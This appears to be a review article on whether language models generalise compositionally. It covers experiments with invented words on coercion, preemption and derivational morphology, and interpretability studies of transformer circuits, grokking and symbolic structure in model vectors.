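Speakers stretch some words beyond their usual uses but won't stretch others. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do the same.

In coercion, a listener reinterprets a word to give it the kind of meaning its context requires. "I drank the bottle" makes no literal sense, so the listener takes "bottle" to mean its contents. "A" normally goes with things that can be counted, so the listener takes "a water" to mean a portion of water.

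Preemption is the inference that a form is unavailable because speakers keep using another form where it would have made sense. Children who say "goed" keep hearing "went" instead, and eventually stop saying "goed". Adjectives such as "asleep", "afraid" and "ashamed" work in a similar way. People rarely say "the asleep cat", although it makes sense and both "the cat is asleep" and "the sleeping cat" are normal. The restriction exists because these adjectives were originally prepositional phrases, but few speakers know this, so they have to learn the restriction from what other people don't say.

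To test coercion, the researchers wrote 60 pairs of short texts about invented objects. In one text, Jim rinses the glempkit, places it on the stove, corks it and lifts it by the rim, and the last sentence is "Then he sipped the glempkit". In the other, Jim blends the tropmir with milk, squirts it from a bottle, dissolves it and spreads it on dough, and the last sentence is "Then he chipped the tropmir". The first text uses the word for a container to mean its contents, which is more common in English than the reverse, used in the second. Two native speakers judged the first kind of text more natural in 94% of cases.

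Qwen3 32B preferred this version 85% of the time, GPT-5.4 75%, and the other five models between 49% and 65%. With 60 pairs, guessing would usually score between 37% and 63%, so only Qwen3 32B, GPT-5.4 and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, at 65%, clearly did better than guessing. All seven models had done better with familiar words, and GPT-4o mini fell from 99% to 60%. The title's claim that models coerce is therefore fair only for the best models. The test also measures only which text sounds more natural, not whether the model understands that Jim drank what was in the glempkit.

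For preemption, the researchers used 40 items adapted from an experiment by Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg. Each item paired an adjective like "asleep" with a near-synonym such as "sleeping" and put each word both before a noun and after "that was". The pairing helps rule out the explanation that speakers avoid "the asleep cat" because being asleep is temporary, since sleeping is equally temporary. In the invented version, "asneld" replaced "asleep" and "blelming" replaced "sleeping". The table shows how often people and five models put each kind of adjective before the noun.

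| | "Asleep" type | "Sleeping" type | "Asneld" type | "Blelming" type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.5% | 85% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45% | 72.5% | 35% | 42.5% |

With real words, every model in the table avoided "the asleep cat" more than "the sleeping cat", as people do. With invented words, people still put words like "asneld" before the noun less often than words like "blelming", by 26 percentage points. The models' differences shrank to 7.5 points or less, or reversed, as GPT-5.4's did.

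The models could distinguish the two kinds of invented adjective. When the researchers asked directly, GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the "asneld" words as restricted and all the "blelming" words as ordinary. Bonial, Post and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise the category but fail to apply it. That is plausible, though a direct question may draw more attention to the initial "a" than judging a whole sentence does. The human figures also come from people producing sentences, while the models chose between two options, so the researchers compare the sizes of the gaps instead of the rates.

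A third experiment used verbs. English speakers say both "sold the document to her sister" and "sold her sister the document", but with verbs of moving something along, such as "push" and "carry", they generally use only the first pattern. Four sentences used an invented verb to mean a kind of selling ("The baker blesped a fresh loaf in exchange for two pound coins") or a kind of transporting ("the forklift brulms the pallets"). The models then chose between "Sarah brulmed the document to her sister" and "Sarah brulmed her sister the document".

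GPT-4o mini chose the second pattern for 35% of the selling verbs and 12.5% of the transporting verbs, and GPT-5.4 did so for 32.5% and 20%. Both differences are in the expected direction but smaller than for real verbs. The other models showed a difference of five percentage points or less. DeepSeek V4-Flash scored exactly 50% for both kinds of verb, real and invented. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the option in the same position would get this score.

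The restriction on "brulm" follows from its meaning, because it applies to a whole class of verbs, so the researchers don't count it as strict preemption. This may be why the two models did somewhat better with "brulm" than with "asneld". Bonial, Post and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to the evidence available. A clash between a word and its context is visible in the text, along with a clue to how to resolve it, but the combinations that speakers avoided never appear there. Training to predict the next word does not directly reward a model for noticing their absence.

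Models also overextend names for things. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed five vision-language models a picture of an object with an invented name, then an altered version, and asked whether the name still applied. They also collected 2,400 ratings of such pairs from 30 people. Both people and models were less willing to extend the name after a change in shape than after a change in texture, but the models still accepted altered objects that people rejected.

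### What models learn from missing forms

Models avoid "the asleep cat", so they learn some restrictions on real words. Two 2026 studies disagree about whether they do this by preemption.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, argue that they do. They compared conventional sentences, such as "donated the books to the library", with unconventional ones, such as "donated the library the books". They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word, averaged it over the sentence, and took the difference for each verb v:

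ΔS(v) = S(unconventional) − S(conventional)

A large ΔS means that the model strongly prefers the conventional form. For Llama 2 7B, ΔS correlated at 0.79 with human judgments of 80 verbs. It averaged 2.36 bits per word for 20 verbs with one dominant alternative and 0.91 for 20 equally common verbs without one. This difference supports preemption over entrenchment, the idea that hearing a verb often in any construction makes speakers less willing to use it in new ones.

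Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on sentences in which the conventional form of ten verbs was three times as frequent as before. This raised the verbs' ΔS by 0.73 bits, whereas tripling the frequency of the unconventional form lowered it by only 0.29 bits. They interpret this asymmetry as a sign of preemption, but acknowledge that the original training data already favoured the conventional forms.

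Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, object to the ΔS measure. For example, when an unconventional sentence has a surprisal of 6 bits per word and a conventional one has 4, ΔS is 2. If extra training on the conventional form lowers its surprisal to 3, ΔS rises to 3, although the surprisal of the unconventional sentence has not changed. Preemption is the claim that the unconventional form becomes less acceptable, so Wang, Shi and Misra measured that form alone.

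Researchers trained models from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, and studied six verbs, including "laugh", "cry" and "smile". Children sometimes say things like "Tom laughed me" and later stop. According to the preemption hypothesis, they stop because they hear sentences like "Tom made me laugh" instead. The researchers removed such sentences from the training data for one verb at a time. For comparison, they trained other models on data with the same number of other uses of the verb removed. If preemption were at work, models that never saw "made me laugh" should assign "laughed me" a higher probability than the comparison models do.

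Models trained without sentences such as "made me laugh" generally assigned a lower probability to "laughed me". Those sentences seem to have served as evidence for "laughed me", probably because many other verbs allow both patterns, as in "boiled the water" and "made the water boil". At individual moments in training, after the model read a sentence like "made me laugh", its surprisal at the two patterns tended to rise or fall together. An effect in the direction that preemption predicts appeared only when such sentences were removed for all verbs, and it was weak.

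Some of the changes to the data were tiny ("smile" appeared in the relevant pattern only 15 times), and the models were small, so larger ones might learn more from such evidence. But the objection to ΔS is sound, and it weakens Guo and colleagues' causal argument. The correlation with human judgments still stands. Models learn to prefer the forms that people prefer for verbs that are common in the training data, but that preference may come from how often each form appeared there, which is information a model lacks for a word like "asneld".

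### Analogy or rule

When a model adds the right ending to a new word, it may have learned a rule, or it may be working by analogy with similar words. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. Earlier researchers had mostly studied regular patterns, for which rules and analogy predict the same answers. SCAN has this problem too, since "jump" behaves exactly like "walk". Hofmann and colleagues instead studied how English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness", where the pattern varies. Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but those in "-ive" and "-ous" take either, as in "sensitivity" and "effectiveness".

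The researchers made 50 invented adjectives of each of the four kinds and recorded which noun GPT-J, a language model with public training data, considered more likely. They compared its choices with those of two much simpler programs trained on the adjectives and nouns in the same data:

- The rule program compares words, derives rules such as "add -ity after -tive", and applies the most reliable rule that fits.
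- The analogy program stores every example, measures how similar the new adjective is to the stored ones, and chooses the ending with the greatest total similarity.

Each program came in two versions. One counted each distinct word once (by type), and the other counted every occurrence (by token). For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule program chose "pepulativity". The analogy program that counted occurrences chose "pepulativeness", because "manipulativeness" occurred 1,544 times in the data and "manipulativity" 26 times. GPT-J also preferred "pepulativeness".

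All the programs matched GPT-J's choices equally well on the regular adjectives. On "-ous" adjectives, the token-based analogy program matched them 70.3% of the time and the best rule program did so 65.7% of the time. On "-ive" adjectives, the scores were 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The advantage of analogy is therefore modest, and neither program fully explains GPT-J's choices.

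Hofmann and colleagues' second argument concerns real words. If a model forms "selfishness" by rule, it does not need to store the word, and the word's frequency in the training data should not matter. But GPT-J was more confident about frequent nouns than rare ones for all ten kinds of adjective tested, including the most regular. The researchers conclude that it handles none of them by rule. The result shows that GPT-J stores information about individual words, but a model could store common words and still apply a rule to words it has never seen. The frequency effect is therefore weaker evidence about invented words.

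People also seem to work partly by analogy, but they count a word such as "manipulativeness" as one example of a pattern however often it occurs, whereas GPT-J and GPT-4 give it more weight each time. When 22 native speakers chose nouns for the same invented adjectives, the analogy program that counted each word once predicted their choices best, matching them on 76% of the "-ive" adjectives and 64% of the "-ous" ones. GPT-J matched 63.2% and 50.3%, and GPT-4 matched 44% and 40%. Both models are old, and it is unclear whether newer ones also give more weight to frequent words.

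If models rely on resemblance to stored words, this might also help explain why they put "asneld" before a noun. "Asneld" resembles "asleep" mainly in how it begins, so a model that goes by overall similarity could easily treat it as an ordinary adjective. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Learning from the prompt or from training

A model can retain a word learned in its weights after the prompt that introduced it is gone, which it can't do with a word learned only in context. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that, in a controlled comparison, models on average generalised new information better when it was in the prompt than when they had learned it by fine-tuning. The experiments covered few models and dealt with new information in general, so they don't show how the two methods would compare on the six tests. The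 result fits Lake and Baroni's difficulty in teaching a translation network the word "daxy".

What a model learned in training can also interfere with its use of information in the prompt. Kim and colleagues asked models to identify how each Korean word was formed, choosing from five methods or an option for words that can't be broken down. Adding a correct definition raised the closed models' accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for newer words, from 48.5% to 59.3%, but by only 3.3 points for older ones, from 53.9% to 57.2%. The researchers suggest that a model's earlier analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. The older and newer words are different sets, so some of the difference may be due to the words themselves. But Tür and colleagues found a similar effect with pictures. Models were least likely to use an invented name when the object already had an ordinary one, such as a chair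 that the prompt called a "blomwich". This resembles the mutual exclusivity bias in people.

None of these studies taught models the same invented words both in the prompt and through fine-tuning, then tested whether the models avoided using them in new positions. Boyd and Goldberg's experiments suggest how to do this. People avoided putting an invented adjective like "asneld" before a noun more strongly after seeing it once or twice in sentences like "the cat is asneld". Bonial, Post and colleagues gave their models no such sentences. Researchers could add them to the prompt for one copy of a model and to the fine-tuning data for another, then test whether either copy avoids "the asneld cat".

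## What happens inside a transformer that generalises

A language model that puts "asneld" before a noun may be applying a faulty rule or copying a similar adjective, and we can't tell which from its answers. Correct answers are ambiguous in the same way, so Vegner and colleagues ask for evidence about a network's representations as well as its behaviour. A trained network is much easier to inspect than a brain, because researchers can record every number it computes, change some of them and run it again.

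### Reading, removing and replacing

Probes, the small classifiers that Yao and Koller used on BART's encoder, show which information a network's vectors contain, but the network may not use all of it. Vegner and colleagues cite work in which probes recovered properties that had nothing to do with the network's task. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which Kobayashi and others trained a transformer on tasks that each combined several hidden variables. A probe could decode the variables from the network's activations (the numbers it computes for a given input), yet the network failed on new combinations. It succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that received the decoded variables as input.

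Ablation means switching off a component, usually by replacing its output with its average over many inputs. If the network then does worse, it needed that component. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because another component may do the same job. Researchers can also ablate everything except one component to see whether that component is enough on its own.

The third method replaces activations from one input with those from another. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, recorded a network's activations on one input, then changed one word so that the answer changed and recorded the activations again. They then reran the original input with a single activation replaced by its counterpart from the second run. If this changes the answer, the network depends on that activation, which a probe can't establish.

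### One instruction, step by step

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, used these methods on a small transformer with two encoder and two decoder layers. They trained it on instructions like those in Lake and Baroni's human experiment, in 10,000 episodes, each with its own colour words and functions. It got 98% of 2,000 new episodes right.

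In one input, the question is "B S A". The study examples are A = red, B = blue and "A S B" = blue red. The last example shows that S swaps the letters on either side of it, so the answer is red blue.

Each layer of the network contains eight attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side. Working backwards from the output, Tang and colleagues identified the heads that matter and what each contributes:

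1. Each letter in the study examples attends to its copy in the question and receives that copy's position. A receives "third" and B receives "first". (S is second.)
2. Each colour attends to its own letter and receives the same information, so red now carries "third" and blue carries "first".
3. In the example "A S B = blue red", each colour after the equals sign attends to its letter before it. Blue stands for B, the third symbol there, and red stands for A, the first.
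4. When the decoder is about to write its first colour, one of its heads attends to the first colour in the example's answer, blue, and receives "third" from step 3.
5. A final head matches this "third" with the colour that carries "third" from the question, which is red, and the network writes red. For the second colour, the same two steps produce "first" and then blue.

The circuit works on positions, so it doesn't matter which letters or colours fill them. In this it resembles the structure-sensitive operations of Fodor and Pylyshyn's Classical machines, although nobody programmed it into the network.

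Tang and colleagues tested their account by swapping the position information of A and B in step 1 while holding the decoder's side fixed. The final head's attention moved from red to blue, as the account predicts. However, several heads do similar work, and the researchers did not show that the swap changes the complete answer. The analysis also took a great deal of manual work, although the network was very small.

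The circuit also fills the slots of only one pattern and doesn't apply one function to the result of another. It therefore can't explain why Lake and Baroni's network failed when Willkomm and colleagues combined two rules in one query.

The finding makes an idea from Russin and colleagues more concrete. They suggest that the procedure that adjusts a network's weights may have no bias towards compositional solutions, while the trained network runs a second learning procedure, in its activations, that does have this bias. In Tang and colleagues' network, the second procedure consists of the five steps above.

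### A better network inside the trained one

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, studied how transformers handle modifiers in new positions. They trained transformers from scratch, some to translate English into Japanese and others to write logical forms. In the 80,000 training examples, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects. In the test sentences, such phrases modified indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

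The researchers then looked for a subnetwork, a part of the trained network that does better than the whole. They trained a mask that switches off some weights and leaves the others unchanged. In most layers, the mask kept between 50% and 70% of the weights. The table shows exact-match accuracy on the new positions, averaged over three runs.

| Task and position | Whole network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
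| Translation, indirect objects | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Translation, subjects | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical forms, indirect objects | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Logical forms, subjects | 0.1% | 12.4% |

These figures show what the trained weights contain, but the subnetwork did not generalise from the original training data alone, because Kumon and Yanaka trained the mask on sentences with modifiers in the new positions. They then tested it on other sentences of the same kind. Earlier work had found that such masks learn little of a task by themselves, but this mask still used information that the original network never had.

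To find out how the subnetworks reach their answers, the researchers erased either phrase boundaries or the grammatical relations between words from the vectors in every layer. After erasure, no linear classifier can predict the erased property better than by always making the same guess. They also checked that the vectors still supported word-by-word translation, where accuracy stayed between 81% and 90%.

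Erasing all the phrase boundaries reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero, so the subnetworks depend on grammar. In the subnetwork for indirect objects, Kumon and Yanaka then erased only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects. They argue that a compositional solution should fail without this information. Accuracy fell much less than when all the boundaries were erased, so they concluded that the subnetwork's solution is partly non-compositional.

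This conclusion depends on the researchers' assumption about what a compositional solution needs. A network with one rule for all modified noun phrases might still work without the information specific to indirect objects. The erasure is linear, and they checked it with linear probes, so some of the information could have survived in another form. But the near-total failure after the broader erasure suggests that most of the grammar the networks use is linearly encoded.

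On the subject sentences, erasing information about modified subjects removed almost all of the subnetwork's accuracy, but erasing information about modified direct objects improved it considerably, especially for logical forms. The network had apparently tied modifiers to direct objects, as the errors on COGS also suggested, and this interfered with a more general solution that it had partly learned.

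Kumon and Yanaka also followed the translation networks through 500 passes over the training data. The accuracy that the subnetwork kept after the erasures had mostly developed by 200 passes, while its accuracy without them kept rising. The network therefore seems to learn the shortcut first and the grammatical solution more slowly. Adding training sentences in which relative clauses modify both kinds of object raised the whole network's accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain depended on the grammatical information, so the more varied data also changed how the network solved the task.

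### Measuring how closely vectors follow structure

Linguists sometimes describe compositionality as a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. A mapping f from expressions to meanings is a homomorphism if combining two expressions and then applying f gives the same result as applying f to each and combining the meanings:

f(x ∗ y) = f(x) · f(y)

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, turned this into a measure of a network's internal vectors, which they call homomorphism error. If Φ(e) is the vector for expression e at some layer, the error at that layer is the average, over many pairs of expressions, of

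d(Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂))

Here ∘ joins two expressions, ⋆ is a small function trained to predict the vector of the whole from the vectors of the parts, and d is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual vectors. An error of zero means that the vectors of the parts fully determine the vector of the whole. An and Du measured the error separately for modifiers, as in "jump twice", and for joined commands, as in "look then walk".

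The researchers trained small transformers on commands like those in SCAN, with at most two verbs in most experiments, and tested them on commands with 5 to 12 verbs. To make learning harder, they inserted between 0 and 15 meaningless words such as "foo" into the training commands. As the number of these words rose, the modifier error grew from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on the test commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to these results had an R² of 0.73, so modifier error accounts for 73% of the variation in accuracy between noise levels.

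This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Accuracy varied by only about five percentage points, and An and Du fitted the curve to the same results it explains, rather than using it to predict new ones. The error for joined commands hardly changed with noise. Error and accuracy barely differed among networks with one to ten layers, so comparing those networks doesn't test the measure. The test also used longer commands, so it gives little evidence about whether the measure would predict success with a new verb such as "jump".

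A more basic problem is that An and Du define the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice", rather than taking it from a point where the network has combined the two words. When they added the modifier error to the training objective, the function ⋆ received both vectors, so it could reach zero error by averaging them, whatever the network had learned. The added objective improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.023), but it is unclear why. The error is also not scaled by the size of the vectors, so a network could reduce it by making all its vectors smaller. The idea behind the measure is sound, but a useful version needs a vector for the whole phrase that is obtained independently of the vectors for its parts.

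### Two-step facts and late generalisation

A model may know that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 but be unable to complete "Barack's wife was born in". Khandelwal and Pavlick measured this compositionality gap. Wang and colleagues studied it with invented facts, which let them control exactly what the network had seen.

The dataset had 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts linking it to other entities, such as a wife or a birthplace. These 40,000 single facts were split into a group of 95% and a group of 5%. The transformer trained on all the single facts, but only on some of the two-step facts, which combine two single facts, from the larger group. One test used the remaining two-step facts from the larger group. The other used two-step facts built from the smaller group, whose single facts the network had never seen combined. Like "jump" in SCAN, these single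 facts appeared in training only on their own.

After about 14,000 steps, the network had learned its training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the first test had never exceeded 9.2%. Researchers would normally stop training there. Wang and colleagues continued for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on the first test rose to nearly 100%. Generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking. Accuracy on the second test stayed at zero even after two million steps.

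The researchers replaced activations at different stages of training to trace the circuit that formed. By the fifth of its eight layers, the network has retrieved the first fact and stored the linking entity, Michelle, at the position of the word "wife". The upper layers then use Michelle and "born in" to retrieve the second fact. Early in training, the upper layers did not do this, and the network seems to have memorised each two-step fact whole.

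Wang and colleagues explain the change by the amount each solution has to store. A network that memorises must store all the single facts and all the two-step facts. A network with the circuit stores the single facts in its lower layers and a second copy of those it needs for the second step in its upper layers, so it never stores more than twice the number of single facts. Training includes a penalty on large weights, which eventually favours the solution that stores less. This account predicts that the ratio of two-step facts to single facts matters more than the amount of data, and it did. With 18 two-step facts for every single fact, the network reached 96.7% on the first test before it had finished learning the training data. Adding entities at the same ratio made no such difference.

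The same account explains the zero result. Training does not push the network to copy a fact into its upper layers if that fact never serves as a second step, so the smaller group's facts are missing from the layers where the circuit looks them up. The network has learned to compose, but only with facts it has practised composing. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites a later analysis that describes this as having to "learn each fact twice", which is unnecessary when the model writes out the intermediate step.

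If separate copies are the problem, a transformer that uses the same weights in every layer should avoid it, because any fact it stores is available in every layer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained such a transformer on data of the same kind, and it eventually learned to answer two-step questions about facts it had never seen in combination. It learned the training data after about 100,000 training steps, but needed about a million to use the linking entity reliably.

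He and colleagues then tested whether this ability extends to facts learned later by training the finished network further on 2,000 new single facts and some old ones. When a new fact came first in a two-step question, the network could often answer at once. When a new fact came second, the network found the linking entity but failed to complete the answer without much more training or many more examples. It had therefore not learned a rule that applies to every fact it was trained on.

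In one version of the experiment, He and colleagues added training questions in which the smaller group's facts appeared only as second steps. Test accuracy rose late, as in ordinary grokking, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that the linking entity did not appear in the middle layers when the network answered. This network later did worse at combining new facts with old ones than a network that had grokked in the ordinary way. The researchers call this "fake grokking". They looked for the entity by converting each layer's vectors into the word they most resemble, so the network may have represented it in a form that this method misses. But the difference in later learning suggests that the two networks work differently.

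### Do the networks use symbols?

Some researchers take findings like these as evidence that networks process symbols. Vegner and colleagues cite Ellie Pavlick, who argued in 2023 that large language models can already encode symbols and operate on them. Pavlick later took a more cautious view in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), written with Thomas Griffiths, Brenden Lake and others. They describe "function vectors", which researchers extract from a model's activations while it works on a few examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. When researchers insert the vector while the model processes an unrelated text, the model starts giving opposites there too. Griffiths and colleagues say that such representations can be read as a form of symbol processing, but warn that many of the known circuits are brittle. For example, one circuit identifies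 who receives the drink in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", but fails after small changes to the sentence structure. They expect the truth to lie between networks that simply implement symbol systems and networks that make symbols unnecessary.

The most extensive evidence for symbol-like structure comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They tested whether a network's vectors fit an equation that Paul Smolensky proposed in the 1980s, in which each part of a structure (a filler) is tied to its position (a role):

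vector = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors of a filler and its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. W and b then transform the sum. For example, let A be 1 and C be 3, and let the first and second positions be the vectors [1, 0] and [0, 1]. The string CA becomes 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1], and AC becomes [1, 3]. Adding the letters' values without their positions would give 4 for both strings.

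McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, OpenAI's openly available language model, while it did arithmetic, logic, code and sentence-rewriting tasks. In every layer, they then replaced the model's own vectors for the input with those from the equation. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its usual level on all six tasks. They also edited single parts. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the one for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. The model then behaved as though it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved adjectives like this worked 98% of the time, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

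In a further test of systematicity, an equation fitted without certain pairings of a word with a role predicted the vectors for those pairings well above chance on every task except arithmetic. It could not have done so if the model had a separate, unrelated code for every pairing.

### What a successful edit proves

An edit can succeed without identifying the mechanism the network uses, and McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own method. If a network coded each word's position by counting from the left, an equation based on counting from both ends would fit it just as well. The equation also covers a family of coding schemes, so a good fit doesn't show which one the network has. And it describes the vectors but not how the network computes them. McCoy and colleagues say they are testing whether the structure is there, and that any close fit is enough for this.

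Other critics question how much such structure affects behaviour. Vegner and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, and describe a transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan that predicted the next turn extremely well. But its implied map of the city contained roads that do not exist, and it often failed when researchers forced it to take a detour. Moisio and colleagues note that compositional representations do not always lead to compositional behaviour.

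McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop well-structured vectors only for combinations that appeared in its training data. They compare this to an early method for representing words as vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen". If "queen" had been missing from the training text, nothing in training would have moved its vector to the right place. Such a network's internal vectors would look compositional, but it would still fail with "hedgehog" as an object. Their test with withheld pairings does not rule this out, because they withheld the pairings only from the equation, and GPT-OSS had probably been trained on them.

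None of these studies recovered a full grammar from a network, which would be the strongest of the three levels of evidence that Willkomm and colleagues distinguish. Tang and colleagues came closest, with an explicit procedure for instructions that contain one function. McCoy and colleagues doubt that networks contain an exact grammar, because they think networks only approximate symbol systems. In one of their tests, a decoder trained to rebuild sentences from GPT-OSS's vectors got 71% right with the real vectors and 96% with the cleaner vectors produced by the equation. They take this to mean that the model has the symbolic structure but implements it imperfectly.

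To settle the dispute, researchers would need to apply these methods to cases where a network's behaviour is in question. For example, they could train a transformer on COGS, whose training set has "hedgehog" only as a subject, fit the equation to the model's vectors for other nouns, and predict the vector for "hedgehog" as an object. If the actual vector matched the prediction but the model's answer was still wrong, the fault would lie in how later layers use a systematic representation. If it did not match, the representation would be unsystematic, however well the equation fitted familiar words.

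A proposed mechanism should also predict a network's mistakes. For Lake and Baroni's network, it would have to explain why the network solves each half of a two-rule query but gets the full query wrong. If researchers extracted a procedure from the network and it produced the same wrong answers on queries they had not used to find it, that would be much stronger evidence for the mechanism than another successful edit. Researchers could also see whether the procedure is a grammar with a faulty rule or a set of separate patterns.
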